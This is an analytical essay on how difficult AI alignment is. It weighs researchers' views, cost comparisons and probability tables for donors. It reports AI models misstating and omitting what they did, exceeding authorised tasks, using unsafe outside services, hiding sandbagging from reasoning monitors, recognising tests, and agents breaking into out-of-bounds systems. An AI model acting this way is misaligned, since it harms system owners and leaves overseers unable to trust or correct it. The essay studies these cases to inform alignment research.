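A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argued that researchers do have evidence about the hard parts, because training has already produced intelligent systems that don't ruthlessly pursue a single goal. The commenter doubted that reinforcement learning would ever be strong enough to undo the benign tendencies these systems start with. That is a good argument about present training methods, but companies have strong commercial reasons to train models much more heavily on long tasks.

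Garriga-Alonso partly accepts this. On his MATS mentor page, he writes that alignment is basically solved for current models, but that the strongest reasons for doubt concern future models trained heavily on results. He adds that future models will probably keep learning after release, so a test before release won't catch every problem. He and Hubinger disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since both think researchers still need to find out what much heavier training on results will do.

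### The Astra models

OpenAI's releases in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at doing only what users had permitted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

The next version was worse. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

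Part of the difficulty was that customers want an assistant both to finish tasks and to respect restrictions, and these can conflict. An assistant that stops at every obstacle is nearly useless, but some obstacles are restrictions it should respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but that it also kept going when it should have asked for permission and sometimes used outside services when this could be unsafe.

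Garriga-Alonso could fairly claim this as an example of failing and trying again, because OpenAI found the faults before release and held the model back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and reward the correct behaviour in further training. But the model had become more capable and less well aligned, and OpenAI did not yet know why. The case provides little evidence about Hubinger's main worry, because OpenAI's tests could detect these faults, but it does show that fixing even detectable faults is not yet routine.

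*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews OpenAI's account of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released later in the autumn. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

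### Reading a model's reasoning

One objection to Garriga-Alonso is that current models may behave well only because they are too weak to gain anything by rebelling. He answers that people can read the reasoning models write down before they act, that this reasoning is mostly honest, and that nobody has seen a model plotting to take over the world. This was a strong answer when he gave it, before the incidents of summer 2026, but it depends on models continuing to write down their real reasoning.

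Models are starting to reveal less in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning text better than its predecessor could and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, the company's monitors did not catch it. GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading monitors in some tests. These results make the absence of visible plotting less reassuring, but they don't show that the models have hidden goals, because most come from tests in which people told the model to hide something, and OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in the reasoning.

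In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives three reasons for the change. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing it down.

Pachocki thinks the fundamental problem is generalisation, meaning whether a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems that were out of bounds. The attack is hard to explain as an attempt to please OpenAI, since it went against the spirit of what the agents had learned elsewhere. He writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If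 alignment depends on such a theory, it is closer to the hard level than to the middle one.

### Comparing alignment with steam engines and Apollo

The early 2026 essay that converted Chris Olah's scale into person-years also tried to place alignment on it. Its author used low, middle and high estimates of the work done on alignment so far, and asked how far steam-engine safety and rocketry had got after the same amount of work.

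| Person-years of work | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves and boiler inspections exist, but at least three quarters of the work remains | About 1945: the V-2 flies 200 miles |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890: close to done | About 1950: American teams have tested captured V-2s and are designing a better version |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: nearly or completely done | About 1954: an American test missile flies 200 miles, and a Moon landing seems decades away |

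The author thought alignment was less complete than steam safety had been at the same point, but further along than rocketry had been. He concluded that alignment will probably take more work than steam safety did and less than the roughly 3.5 million person-years that Apollo took, unless it needs a new way of thinking.

This conclusion depends almost entirely on his guess that the work is 10% to 20% complete. If 10,000 person-years is 10% to 20% of the job, the whole job will take 50,000 to 100,000, but if it is only 0.3%, alignment will take about as much work as Apollo. Nobody can measure which figure is right the way historians can for steam safety in 1870, because historians know how that work ended.

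The comparison is also uneven because the steam figure includes only safety work, while the Apollo figure includes all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. Ryan Kidd's estimate for the Apollo programme, 810,000 person-years, is less than a quarter of that Apollo figure. The author also based his view that alignment is ahead of 1954 rocketry partly on investors' large bets that companies will build and control human-level AI, but those bets are better evidence of confidence in AI products than of progress on alignment.

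One reader objected that researchers now get much more done in a year than they did in the 19th century. The author replied that his guess about completion already allowed for this, because he based it mostly on the past five years. That is a reasonable answer, but the argument again depends entirely on the guess. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that alignment could take far more work than has been done so far and still be feasible.

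### What individual estimates mean

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ partly because researchers are answering different questions. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so on his view more alignment research could reduce the risk by at most 5–8 percentage points. His estimate is fairly close to the easy level, though a 5% chance of extinction is still enormous.

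Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. His number is similar to Dalrymple's, but he fits the middle level better because he thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. He also expects many methods to fail once models are far beyond human ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, so he worries as much about the companies as about the technical problem. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" doesn't show how much of the danger he attributes to alignment.

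These are the views of a few prominent people, not a representative sample. But even a large survey would not help a donor much if it asked only about the chance of catastrophe. Two researchers could both answer 10%, one because she thinks alignment is easy but companies are reckless, the other because he thinks alignment is very hard but governments will probably stop AI development in time. It would be more useful to ask how much the risk would fall if the field had twice as many researchers or five more years.

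### Whether the judges are biased

AI companies employ many of the people best placed to judge how hard alignment is. These employees see models before the public does, but they share their employers' stake in alignment being moderately hard. That view could also be overrepresented among them without any dishonesty, because people who think alignment is trivial have little reason to join a safety team, and people who think it is impossible may refuse to work for the company.

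Independent researchers have incentives too. Garriga-Alonso warns that people who work on a problem benefit from making it look bigger, because this protects their jobs and sense of importance. That applies to safety nonprofits and to people who have warned of disaster for decades. He has less of this incentive himself, but he has just left the field, which gives him a reason to believe that leaving was right.

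Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". This is awkward for a company that raises money to scale, although a leading company could also gain from rules that slow its rivals. Hubinger first wrote his essay for colleagues at Anthropic, so he probably did not mean it as advertising, but most of the people he thanks for comments also worked there. His 2024 estimates are more useful than general worry because readers can see which one he lowered and why.

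### What should change the estimate

Some evidence is almost equally likely however hard alignment is, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Examples include a pleasant conversation with a model and a good score on a test the model may have recognised. A dramatic failure, such as blackmail in a test, is also weak evidence that alignment is hard if people can easily detect the behaviour and train it away.

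Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso both want a more informative experiment, in which researchers would train a model heavily on long tasks, as companies may do in future, and see whether it develops bad goals that it hides. The researchers would have to look inside the model as well as at its behaviour, because a model with such goals might behave perfectly.

For the more hopeful donor in the earlier model, the training programme had an average effect of +0.23 percentage points. The next table shows how three observations would change that average. The probabilities are invented.

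| Observation | Chance of seeing it if alignment is easy, middle, hard or infeasible | Programme's average effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A new model passes the usual alignment tests | 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% | +0.27 |
| Heavy training on long tasks produces no hidden bad goals | 80%, 50%, 20%, 10% | +0.62 |
| The same training does produce them | 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% | −0.15 |

Results from the usual tests barely change the average, but the experiment's result could nearly triple it or make it negative. A good result would still leave some doubt, because the researchers might have failed to find the goals or used a model too weak to form them.

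If OpenAI fixes the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra by ordinary training and the fix holds in several stronger models, alignment is more likely to be easy. If every generation needs new methods but researchers keep finding them, it looks more like the middle level. The middle and hard levels differ in whether extra people help. If the field triples in size and learns much faster how to supervise work that nobody can check, the problem was mostly a lack of effort. If it publishes three times as many papers and still doesn't know how to supervise such work, the solution probably depends on research that must be done in sequence, which takes time however many people work on it.

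The levels depend on how much time is left, so news about AI progress can also change the level, even if we learn nothing new about alignment. In the earlier model, the easy task takes 5,000 researcher-years. If dangerous AI were four years away instead of eight, 1,000 researchers would complete only 4,000 researcher-years of work, too little even for the easy task unless AI tools or new recruits made up the difference. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years. If he is right, someone who has become more optimistic about alignment itself could still reasonably become more pessimistic about solving it in time.
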